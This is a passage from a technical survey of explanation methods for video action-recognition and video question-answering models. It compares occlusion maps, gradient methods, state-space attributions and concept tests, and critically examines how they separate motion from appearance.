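| Freezing an earlier frame | Movement | The appearance, then a jump when the clip resumes |
| Texture sampled from the surroundings | The object | Flicker, if each frame gets a fresh sample |

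Blurring a region leaves its movement in place, so a low score doesn't show that the movement was unimportant. Freezing isolates movement better, but it can create a sudden jump when it ends. If a ball travels 2 pixels per frame and the picture freezes for four frames, the ball jumps 10 pixels in the next frame, and the network may react to the jump. Freezing is better for testing whether movement mattered, and filling the region with a constant colour or sampled texture is better for testing whether the object did. Running two of these methods is worthwhile, because regions whose scores change a lot between them deserve less trust.

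The second branch of a two-stream network receives optical flow computed beforehand, so painting over the frames leaves the runner's movement fully visible in the flow. One has to edit both inputs, or recompute the flow from the edited frames and accept that the edges of the painted area may appear as motion. Zero flow means that nothing moves, so it is a more natural baseline for the second branch than a black picture is for the first.

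Adaptive occlusion deals with moving objects by moving the cover. Uchiyama and colleagues, whose Grad-CAM maps had no time axis left, place 196 points evenly over the first frame and let the optical flow carry each one through the clip. A square of 16 by 16 pixels stays centred on each point, so it keeps hiding the same arm or ball. Different parts of a body tend to move together, so they compare the points' paths and merge each square with the three whose movements are most similar. If $\Omega_i$ is the resulting mask, 0 where it hides the clip $V$ and 1 elsewhere, the map is

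$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\Omega_i \odot V)\; \Omega_i$$

where $f$ is the score of the class and $N$ the number of masks. A region ends up bright if the score stayed high while it was visible and fell when it was hidden. (The sum always divides by $N$, so a place that many moving squares cross gets a lower total for that reason alone.)

A second version avoids the many runs by multiplying the gradient at each hidden pixel by the difference between the pixel and the average of its surroundings. It discards pixels whose replacement would raise the score. Because this version of occlusion relies on gradients, it can again give misleading results where the gradient is flat. The table gives the results for R3D, another three-dimensional network, on UCF101. Lower deletion scores and higher insertion scores are better.

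| Method | Deletion | Insertion | Insertion minus deletion | Seconds per map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.206 | 0.632 | 0.426 | 0.021 |
| Fixed blocks | 0.160 | 0.585 | 0.424 | 4.759 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.058 | 0.357 | 0.299 | 2.256 |
| STEP | 0.146 | 0.560 | 0.414 | 18.706 |
| Adaptive occlusion | 0.158 | 0.646 | 0.489 | 0.728 |
| Adaptive occlusion, gradient version | 0.193 | 0.621 | 0.428 | 0.302 |

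Adaptive occlusion has the best balance, and STEP takes almost 900 times as long as Grad-CAM without beating it. Grad-CAM's map has only 16 cells and no time axis, yet it does about as well as every other method except adaptive occlusion. Finding the right moment evidently adds little to a method's score on these tests, at least on short clips that show one action throughout. Adaptive occlusion doesn't find the right moment either, because each mask hides an object for as long as it stays in view. The method can show, for example, that a ball mattered, but not whether it mattered at the throw or at the catch.

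SmoothGrad has by far the best deletion score here, but it was the worst method when Lin and colleagues kept only the highlighted parts. It scatters its highest scores over many separate pixels, so removing them damages the whole picture, while keeping only them leaves specks. Deleting pixels in random order might score well for the same reason, but neither paper includes a random ordering.

The differences between methods are smaller on newer networks. For TimeSformer, a video transformer, insertion minus deletion was 0.075 for SmoothGrad, 0.072 and 0.069 for the two versions of adaptive occlusion, and 0.071 for Grad-CAM. These differences are too small to justify choosing one method over another.

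### Maps for current video networks

Low resolution is less of a problem with transformers. According to *Detecting Temporal Concepts in Video Transformers via a No-False-Positives Test* (2026), VideoMAE turns 16 frames of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 8 by 14 by 14 tokens, and V-JEPA2 turns 16 slightly larger frames into 8 by 16 by 16. Each VideoMAE token covers two frames and 16 by 16 pixels. This grid is four times as fine in time as the 2 by 7 by 7 grid and twice as fine along each side of the picture. The grid stays the same through all the layers, but, as in text models, a token in a late layer may no longer represent its own position.

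Recent applied work still builds on attention and gradients. *Emoception* (2026) uses ViViT, another video transformer, to recognise changes in players' arousal from footage of their games. To compute its maps, it weights each layer's attention by gradients and then combines the layers by rollout. The paper rules out adapting layer-wise relevance propagation because it would take too much computation.

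An older alternative builds the map into the network. Meng, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Spatio-temporal Attention for Video Action Recognition*, train a classifier that computes a mask for each frame and a weight for each moment. Training pushes the weights towards a single peak over time, on the assumption that a clip usually contains one activity. If someone jumps twice, training still encourages a map with one peak, regardless of how the rest of the network uses the second jump.

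State-space models are a newer architecture for long clips. They read the tokens one after another and update a fixed-size state, which makes the cost grow only in proportion to the length. The state after $L$ tokens is

$$h_L = \sum_{s=1}^{L} \Big(\prod_{r=s+1}^{L} a_r\Big) \odot b_s$$

where $b_s$ is what token $s$ adds and $a_r$ is the fraction of the state that survives step $r$. The model computes both from the clip, but once the clip has gone through, they are just numbers, and the sum splits exactly into one contribution per token. Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026), in *READ*, use this to explain VideoMamba, an action classifier of this type, without a backward pass through the network. In each block of layers they take every token's contribution to the position that the classifier reads, project it onto the direction that raises the score of the chosen class, and add up the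 blocks. The split within a block is exact. Adding up the blocks is an approximation, because it ignores what later blocks do to the output of earlier ones.

VideoMamba reads the clip in both directions, and in the backward direction it reaches the classifier's position last, immediately after the first frame. If 99 percent of the state survives each step and a frame has 196 tokens, equal content one frame further away arrives with only 14 percent of the strength ($0.99^{196} \approx 0.14$). Trędowicz and colleagues therefore divide each frame's score by the square root of how much *could* have reached the classifier from there. The correction helps to show which frames stand out for this action, but it hides the fact that the classifier depends less on the last frames because it receives little from them. A strictly faithful map should leave those frames dim.

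They tested READ on three sizes of VideoMamba and three video datasets, comparing it with integrated gradients, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for such models, and Layer-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM that weights each cell separately. They also included random maps and maps that always point to the centre, which the older video papers mostly lacked. They describe READ's faithfulness as competitive with that of methods that need much more computation, which is a claim more about efficiency than accuracy. They didn't compare READ with STEP, F-EP or adaptive occlusion.

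### Answers in words

Some models answer questions about a video in sentences, which combines the difficulties of video and generated text. If a clip has 32 frames of 196 tokens each and the answer has 50 tokens, the full matrix has 313,600 scores for the visual tokens alone. Hiding each visual token once takes 6,272 runs of a very large model.

Bargal and colleagues made an early attempt in 2017 with a network that writes captions. For the caption "A man is talking about a phone", they started the backward pass at a single word. The map for "man" was bright only in frames with the man, and the map for "phone" only in frames with the phone. On photographs, where boxes for the words were available, their map pointed to the right place 51.2 percent of the time, compared with 49.2 percent for always pointing to the centre.

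The method in *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) is probably the best tested of the recent ones. It ranks image tokens and prompt words by how much the answer depends on them. The paper compares it with seven other methods on six visual reasoning benchmarks and reports that removing its highest-ranked tokens lowers the probability of the original answer faster than removing those chosen by any other method. According to the paper, methods made for text rank visual evidence too low because an image can influence the answer through several reasoning steps, and these methods follow only some of those paths. A method that ranks image regions well may still rank moments poorly, so the removal test is worth repeating on each long clip.

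*Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (2025) finds another source of error, which is that earlier words in the answer interfere with the maps of later ones. In "a man throws a frisbee", for instance, the word "frisbee" depends partly on the words before it, so its map may highlight the man. *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (2025) at least lets users choose between maps for single words and maps for whole sentences, but it demonstrates them on still pictures.

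Work on video models has mostly cut connections inside the model instead of drawing maps. *Map the Flow* (2025) stops visual tokens from using earlier frames in nine neighbouring layers at a time and measures how far the probability of the answer falls. In its examples, the probability fell by 44.8 percent for a question about the direction of movement and by 18.0 percent for one about a change of scene. With the connections cut, the model answered that a purple sphere moved left when it had moved right. *An Empirical Study on How Video-LLMs Answer Video Questions* (2025) made similar cuts and found that the models rely more on direct connections between the words and the visual tokens than on connections among the visual tokens. The two findings are compatible, since a question about direction needs a comparison between frames and many other questions don't. A bright token on a map may therefore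 reflect its own patch in one answer and a comparison with earlier frames in another.

The least compute-intensive first step is to find out which words of the answer depend on the video. *Video-KTR* (2026) does this during training by masking the whole video and recording how much the logit of each generated word shifts. It then shuffles the frames and records the shift again, which picks out words such as "first" and "then". This takes only two extra runs for the entire answer. One can then explain only the words whose logits shifted, by hiding each of eight stretches of the clip in turn and then each cell of a 7 by 7 grid within the most influential stretch. That takes 57 runs instead of 6,272. Like all methods that hide one part at a time, this search misses evidence that appears in two stretches.

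A model can also supply its own evidence. *Evidence-Backed Video Question Answering* (2026) sets a task in which models must give an answer, the stretch of video that supports it, and an outline of the relevant objects in every frame. This evidence is much easier to read than a heatmap, but a model could produce a sensible outline after reaching its answer in some other way. A direct check is to remove the cited stretch and ask the question again. If the answer and its probability stay the same, the model didn't need that stretch.

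## Testing whether a video map shows motion, order or appearance

A bright patch over a tennis racket can mean that the classifier relies on how the racket looks, on its swing, or on the swing coming before the ball's flight. A space-time map gives each region a single score, so it doesn't show which of these mattered. *Disentangling Where and When* (Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli, 2026) gives the example of a kitchen robot. If the robot recognises "put down plate" mainly by the plate, it will fail when a hand covers the plate. If it relies on the downward movement, it will make mistakes when someone lowers a different object.

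### Naming an action from a single frame

A model can often recognize an action from appearance alone. Dwibedi (2018) called averaging the features of single frames a "formidable baseline" for action recognition on many datasets. The average is the same whatever order the frames are in, so such a classifier can't use order. In 2016, He and colleagues removed the people from clips in UCF101, a standard dataset of 101 actions, and found that the action was often still recognizable from the background.

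Appearance helps identify some actions more than others. In *Only Time Can Tell*, Sevilla-Lara, Zha and colleagues (2019) shuffled the frames of clips to find the actions for which time matters. Their examples are yawning, sneezing and crying, which are hard to tell apart without the frame order.

It is hard to measure how much a classifier depends on motion, because removing motion usually damages the clip in other ways. *What Makes a Video a Video* (Huang, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2018) introduces two tools to limit that damage. One generates the frames missing from a thinned-out clip, and the other selects frames that suit a classifier deprived of motion. Simpler methods had put the effect of motion at 25 percent on UCF101 and 15 percent on Kinetics, a large collection of online clips. With the new tools, the estimates fell to 6 and 5 percent, so most of the apparent effect came from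 the way the simpler methods removed motion. Because one of the tools looks for good frames, the lower estimates don't show that a classifier would do as well with arbitrary ones.

Kowal, Siam and colleagues (2022), in *A Deeper Dive Into What Deep Spatiotemporal Networks Encode*, examined the activations of units inside video networks. They call information static if a single frame contains it, and dynamic if it requires several frames. They separated the two using pairs of clips. A dynamic pair shows the same video in two painting styles, so the movement matches but colours and textures differ. A static pair shows the same frames in different orders. If a unit's activation is similar for both clips in static pairs, the unit encodes static information.

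For a layer with $N$ units, they take the correlation $S_F$ across pairs that share factor $F$ and convert it into a number of units:

$$N_F = N\,\frac{e^{S_F}}{e^{S_{\text{static}}} + e^{S_{\text{dynamic}}} + e^{S_{\text{identical}}}}$$

$S_{\text{identical}}$ compares a clip with itself, so it equals 1. The formula's percentages aren't literal counts of units. If a layer had a static correlation of 1 and a dynamic correlation of 0, the formula would still label 16 percent of its units dynamic and only 42 percent static, so the measure is better for comparing networks than for estimating what percentage of units are static or dynamic.

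Nearly every single-stream network trained on Kinetics was heavily biased towards static information. Several three-dimensional convolutional networks had about as many dynamic units as C2D, whose filters work on one frame at a time. The main exceptions process closely spaced frames, either alone or in the fast branch of a two-branch network called SlowFast. The bias also depended on the training data. Diving48, a dataset of dives that researchers had assumed to require motion information, favoured static information. Something-Something V2 (SSv2), in which people push, lift and drop everyday objects, was a better test of dynamics.

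Kowal and colleagues also found single units that encode both kinds of information. Grad-CAM's map is a weighted sum of the feature maps of such units, so no choice of weights can separate the two kinds. However, a layer can encode movement that the final decision ignores, so finding out what the decision uses requires changing the clip.

### Comparing changes in the map with changes in the prediction

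Four edits to the whole clip cover most questions.

| Edit | What changes | What stays | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat one frame throughout | All movement and order | The look of that frame | The chosen frame may lack the object |
| Shuffle the frames | Order and continuity | Every frame | Sudden jumps that no real clip contains |
| Reverse the clip | The direction of every movement | Every frame, and smooth motion | Some actions, such as clapping, look the same backwards |
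| Replace the background | The scene | The person and the movement | Visible edges, or a scene that doesn't follow the camera |

After each edit, one recomputes the map and the probability of the *original* class. If $T$ is the edit, $M$ the map and $p_c$ the probability, the two numbers to compare are

$$\rho\big(M(x),\, T^{-1}M(Tx)\big) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \log p_c(x) - \log p_c(Tx)$$

where $\rho$ is a rank correlation and $T^{-1}$ puts the frames of the new map back in their original order. Without that step, reversing the clip would seem to move every highlight. A repeated frame has no order to restore, so there one compares where the maps are bright within the picture. It also helps to brighten the clip slightly and repeat the comparison, which shows how much the map varies when nothing important has changed.

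A made-up two-frame classifier shows how a map can stay the same while the predicted probability falls sharply. Its score for "lifting a cup" is the cup's height in the second frame minus its height in the first, and a logistic function turns the score into a probability. The cup's height is 1 in the low frame and 3 in the high frame. The attributions are gradient times input.

| Invented clip | Score | Probability of "lifting" | Low frame | High frame |
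|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, then high | +2 | 0.88 | −1 | +3 |
| High, then low | −2 | 0.12 | +1 | −3 |
| High frame twice | 0 | 0.50 | – | −3 and +3 |

Reversing the clip cuts the probability from 0.88 to 0.12. Both signs flip, but a map of absolute values gives the low frame 1 and the high frame 3 in either order, so it correlates perfectly with the original map. The map correctly shows that the high frame has more influence, but it doesn't show that a high cup is evidence for lifting, since a high cup at the start is evidence against it. The map of the frozen clip has two bright frames even though nothing in the clip suggests lifting. Keeping the signs would have revealed the change here, but in a deep network one usually has to rely on the prediction to detect it.

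If the prediction stays the same when the clip is frozen, appearance is sufficient, but the network may still use movement. A tennis classifier might recognize the sport from either the court or the swing, and freezing the clip removes only the swing. Changing the style while preserving the movement, as in Kowal and colleagues' restyled videos, would show whether the swing is also sufficient.

When a prediction depends on movement, freezing part of the picture can show where that movement occurs. One can freeze the map's bright region and, separately, a dark region of the same size. If the probability falls only when the bright region is frozen, movement there probably mattered, which the map alone couldn't show.

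### Subtracting the still picture and dividing credit among frames

Hiley, Preece and colleagues (2019), in *Discriminating Spatial and Temporal Relevance in Deep Taylor Decompositions for Explainable Activity Recognition*, used the freezing test to compute the map itself. They explained the original clip with deep Taylor decomposition, which is closely related to layer-wise relevance propagation. For each frame, they then made a clip that repeats only that frame, and treated its explanation as the frame's spatial relevance. Subtracting this spatial relevance from the original explanation gives an estimate of the relevance due to motion.

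The invented cup example shows a problem with this subtraction. In the original clip, the high frame comes second and scores +3. In the frozen clip, the copy in second place also scores +3, so subtracting frame by frame leaves zero for motion, although the decision depends entirely on movement. Adding up the scores of both copies before subtracting gives a spatial relevance of 0 and leaves the full +3 for motion. The result therefore depends on how the subtraction is done, which has nothing to do with the network. The paper demonstrates the method on only two clips from UCF101.

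In *Explaining Motion Relevance for Activity Recognition in Video Deep Learning Models* (2020), Hiley and colleagues kept only the places where relevance changes quickly over time. This works with several explanation methods and makes the maps simpler. But if a network recognises a ball purely by its colour, the relevance still moves with the ball as it flies across the picture, so the filter will keep the ball and label it as motion.

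*Play Fair* (Price and Damen, 2020) divides the class score among whole frames instead of regions, using a version of Shapley values for sequences of varying length. The paper explains two classifiers on Something-Something this way. To leave a frame out, the method gives the classifier a shorter clip, so it doesn't have to invent a replacement. The paper also gives an approximation whose computation grows only in proportion to the number of frames. Negative values mark distracting frames, which a map without signs can't show.

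Frame credits still don't separate appearance from order. Suppose a classifier compares the two frames of the cup clip and gives a score of 0 to either frame alone and 2 to the pair. Each frame then gets a Shapley value of 1. A classifier that adds 1 for the appearance of each frame produces the same values. The two classifiers differ in their interaction, which is the pair's score minus the sum of the single-frame scores. It is 2 for the classifier that compares frames and 0 for the one that adds them up. Reversing the clip would also distinguish them.

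### Separate masks for where and when

Vasu and colleagues optimise an appearance mask and a motion mask together. The appearance mask, like STEP's, keeps some positions in each frame sharp and blurs the rest. The motion mask has one number per frame. Frames with values above 0.5 stay, and every other frame becomes a copy of the nearest one that stays. For classifiers that predict a verb and a noun separately, such as "put down" and "plate", the objective is to preserve both predictions while keeping the masks small. A separation penalty applies when the appearance mask keeps anything in a frame that the motion mask removes.

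Vasu and colleagues tested the method on two kitchen datasets, EPIC-Kitchens-55 and EGTEA Gaze+, and on SSv2, with eight frames per clip. The table shows the results on the motion axis for TSM. The comparison methods, STEP and Extremal Perturbation, normally produce one mask, so they added a motion mask to each. Lower deletion scores and higher insertion scores are better.

| Data | Method | Deletion | Insertion | Frames kept |
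|---|---|---|---|---|
| EGTEA Gaze+ | Extremal Perturbation | 0.77 | 0.79 | 61.6% |
| EGTEA Gaze+ | STEP | 0.79 | 0.84 | 81.8% |
| EGTEA Gaze+ | Where-and-when masks | 0.25 | 0.79 | 37.9% |
| EPIC-Kitchens-55 | Extremal Perturbation | 0.50 | 0.53 | 61.5% |
| EPIC-Kitchens-55 | STEP | 0.62 | 0.70 | 89.8% |
| EPIC-Kitchens-55 | Where-and-when masks | 0.21 | 0.66 | 24.5% |
| SSv2 | Extremal Perturbation | 0.39 | 0.40 | 64.4% |
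| SSv2 | STEP | 0.44 | 0.48 | 86.7% |
| SSv2 | Where-and-when masks | 0.11 | 0.25 | 22.1% |

The deletion scores probably don't measure motion alone. The motion test starts from the clip that the appearance mask has already blurred, and the separation penalty leaves almost no sharp pixels in the frames outside the motion mask. Freezing the selected frames replaces them with those blurred frames, so the plate disappears along with its movement. In an ablation on EGTEA Gaze+, adding the separation penalty cut the motion deletion score from 0.48 to 0.08, which fits this explanation. Freezing frames in the unblurred clip would be a fairer test.

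On SSv2, the dataset that depends most on motion, keeping only the selected frames preserved the prediction in just 13 percent of clips. Vasu and colleagues argue that insertion favours large masks. They tested this by enlarging artificial masks from 5 to 60 percent of the clip, which raised insertion scores by 16 to 61 percent but improved deletion scores by only 9 to 12 percent. However, they held the proportion of highly ranked positions constant, so the largest masks contained twelve times as many of these positions as the smallest, and a bias towards size doesn't explain all of the rise in insertion scores.

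SSv2 labels have no separate verb and noun, so for this dataset the method adds a term that pushes the motion mask towards frames with a lot of optical flow. In a test on 50 clips, the correlation between the mask and the amount of movement was 0.37 with this term and −0.21 without it. Without the term, the mask gave slightly more weight to calmer frames and had a better deletion score (0.096 against 0.152). The term makes the mask more plausible by making it look more like a map of motion.

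Even with separate verb and noun labels, the two masks don't cleanly divide motion from appearance. Vasu and colleagues report that at the end of the optimisation on EGTEA Gaze+, the verb's gradient on the appearance mask was typically 0.85 times as large as the noun's. This makes sense because a sink can suggest "wash" as well as "plate". A frame can also end up in the motion mask because it is the only one that shows the plate clearly.

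The most useful result is a list of verbs that the classifier may recognise without using motion. In clips that it labelled "wash", the motion mask kept an average of 0.8 of the eight frames, while the classifier was about 90 percent confident. Vasu and colleagues suggest that it recognises washing from the sink and running water. They propose repeating the most salient frame throughout the clip to see whether the classifier stays confident, but they don't report running this test.

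That test is necessary because the list includes only five "wash" clips, and an average of 0.8 means that at least one had no frame above the threshold. Under the paper's formula, each frame in such a clip becomes a copy of a neighbour, and because the neighbours differ, some movement can remain. An empty motion mask is therefore weaker evidence of a static shortcut than it seems.

### Testing a concept instead of a region

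Concept methods ask whether a property, such as a moving racket, affects the prediction. Saha, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Explainability in Video Action Recognition*, adapted TCAV, an established method for images, and called the result Video-TCAV. One collects examples of a concept, records a layer's activations for them, and trains a linear classifier to separate them from other examples. The direction $v$ at right angles to the dividing plane represents the concept. If $S_c$ is the class score and $a(x)$ the layer's activations for video $x$, the concept supports the class in that video when

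$$\nabla_a S_c(x) \cdot v > 0$$

The result is the share of videos for which this holds. It describes a whole class, whereas a heatmap describes one clip. It can also be used to compare a moving racket with a motionless one in the same place.

Saha and colleagues tested a Video Swin Transformer trained on Kinetics, using 30 videos of one class, "playing tennis". An object detector found people, rackets and balls. They made static concepts by repeating a cropped picture to form a video, and dynamic ones by tracking the object through the clip. In the early layers, neither kind stood out much from random concepts. Dynamic concepts became more important with depth, and in the final layer the network exclusively favoured them over their static versions.

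This seems to contradict the findings of static bias, but the comparison is flawed. Every real tennis video contains some movement and a repeated picture contains none, so the direction that separates them may only indicate whether a clip contains movement. A moving object unrelated to tennis would be a better control than a motionless racket.

Saha and colleagues base their case against Grad-CAM on two clips and on earlier papers. In one clip, the map highlights the moving rackets. In the other, it highlights the court and leaves out the players, which they count as a limitation of the method. But the map is right if the network relies on the court, which is quite likely given the known bias towards scenery. They also cite the finding that random networks can produce maps like those of trained ones, but Grad-CAM passed Adebayo and colleagues' test for this. Video-TCAV couldn't have detected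 reliance on the court, because Saha and colleagues tested only for people, rackets and balls. They didn't run a user study.

*TraCE* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) derives its movement concepts from the data. It tracks pixels through 16 frames by optical flow, keeps the 5 percent of foreground paths with the most movement, and groups similar paths into trajectory concepts. A concept might be a short leftward slide, whether made by a hand or a box. A language model that accepts video lists the visible objects and scenes as further concepts. TraCE then adds a layer to a frozen video network to score all these concepts, followed by a linear classifier. A concept's contribution to a class is its activation multiplied by its weight for that class.

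These contributions are exact for the new classifier. They don't show how the frozen network computed the concept scores or explain the classifier that TraCE replaces. Accuracy fell by an average of 1.0 percentage point on four action datasets.

The best test used Chiral SSv2, which has 32 classes in opposite pairs, such as pulling something left to right and right to left. TraCE identified the direction correctly in 81.1 percent of the 572 clips with a labelled direction. When Lee and colleagues reversed the clips, the predicted direction also reversed in 79.2 percent of cases. The figure was much higher for downward movements (94.0 percent) than for upward ones (55.8 percent).

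When they then switched off the concepts that matched the true direction, accuracy fell from 81.1 to 56.9 percent. Accuracy was 82.2 percent after they switched off the same number of concepts for the opposite direction, and 82.1 percent after they switched off random concepts for any wrong direction. A heatmap doesn't allow an equivalent experiment, because leftward and rightward movement can occupy the same pixels. They repeated the experiment on questions about videos, but with only 28 clips, and the model had answered correctly on 13 of them.

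Lee and colleagues also showed 50 people pairs of explanations and asked which one better helped them understand the prediction. At least 93 percent of responses favoured TraCE over concepts based on body poses or verbal descriptions of movement. About 78 percent favoured it over SALF-CBM, which combines a heatmap with concept labels. In a further study on questions about videos, 50 participants preferred TraCE to the pose-based explanations in 85.6 percent of comparisons and to the verbal ones in 70.4 percent.

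Preferences measure plausibility, and nobody had to predict what the model would do next. A rating task had a better control, because it also paired clips with randomly chosen concepts. People rated how well a trajectory concept matched the clips that activated it most at 4.22 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.67 for a random concept beside the same clips. For pose concepts, the average was about 2.5 whether the concept was the matching one or a random one.

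Lee and colleagues object that a heatmap may mix the player's kick, the ball's flight and the surrounding pitch. The objection is logically sound, and the invented cup illustrates a similar problem. But they offer little direct evidence that such a heatmap misleads people, since they didn't compare TraCE with Grad-CAM or any other plain heatmap. TraCE itself uses Grad-CAM to show where in the picture a concept is active.

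The moving and static concepts are also not fully separate. With a classifier trained only on object and scene concepts, TraCE still reached 74.6 percent on Chiral SSv2, compared with 80.7 percent for trajectories alone. If opposite actions involve the same objects in the same places, a list of objects shouldn't be enough to tell left from right that often. The likely reason is that TraCE computes its object scores from features of the entire clip, so a score named "bottle cap" can also carry information about how the cap moved. Computing the object and scene scores from a single repeated frame would keep movement out of them.
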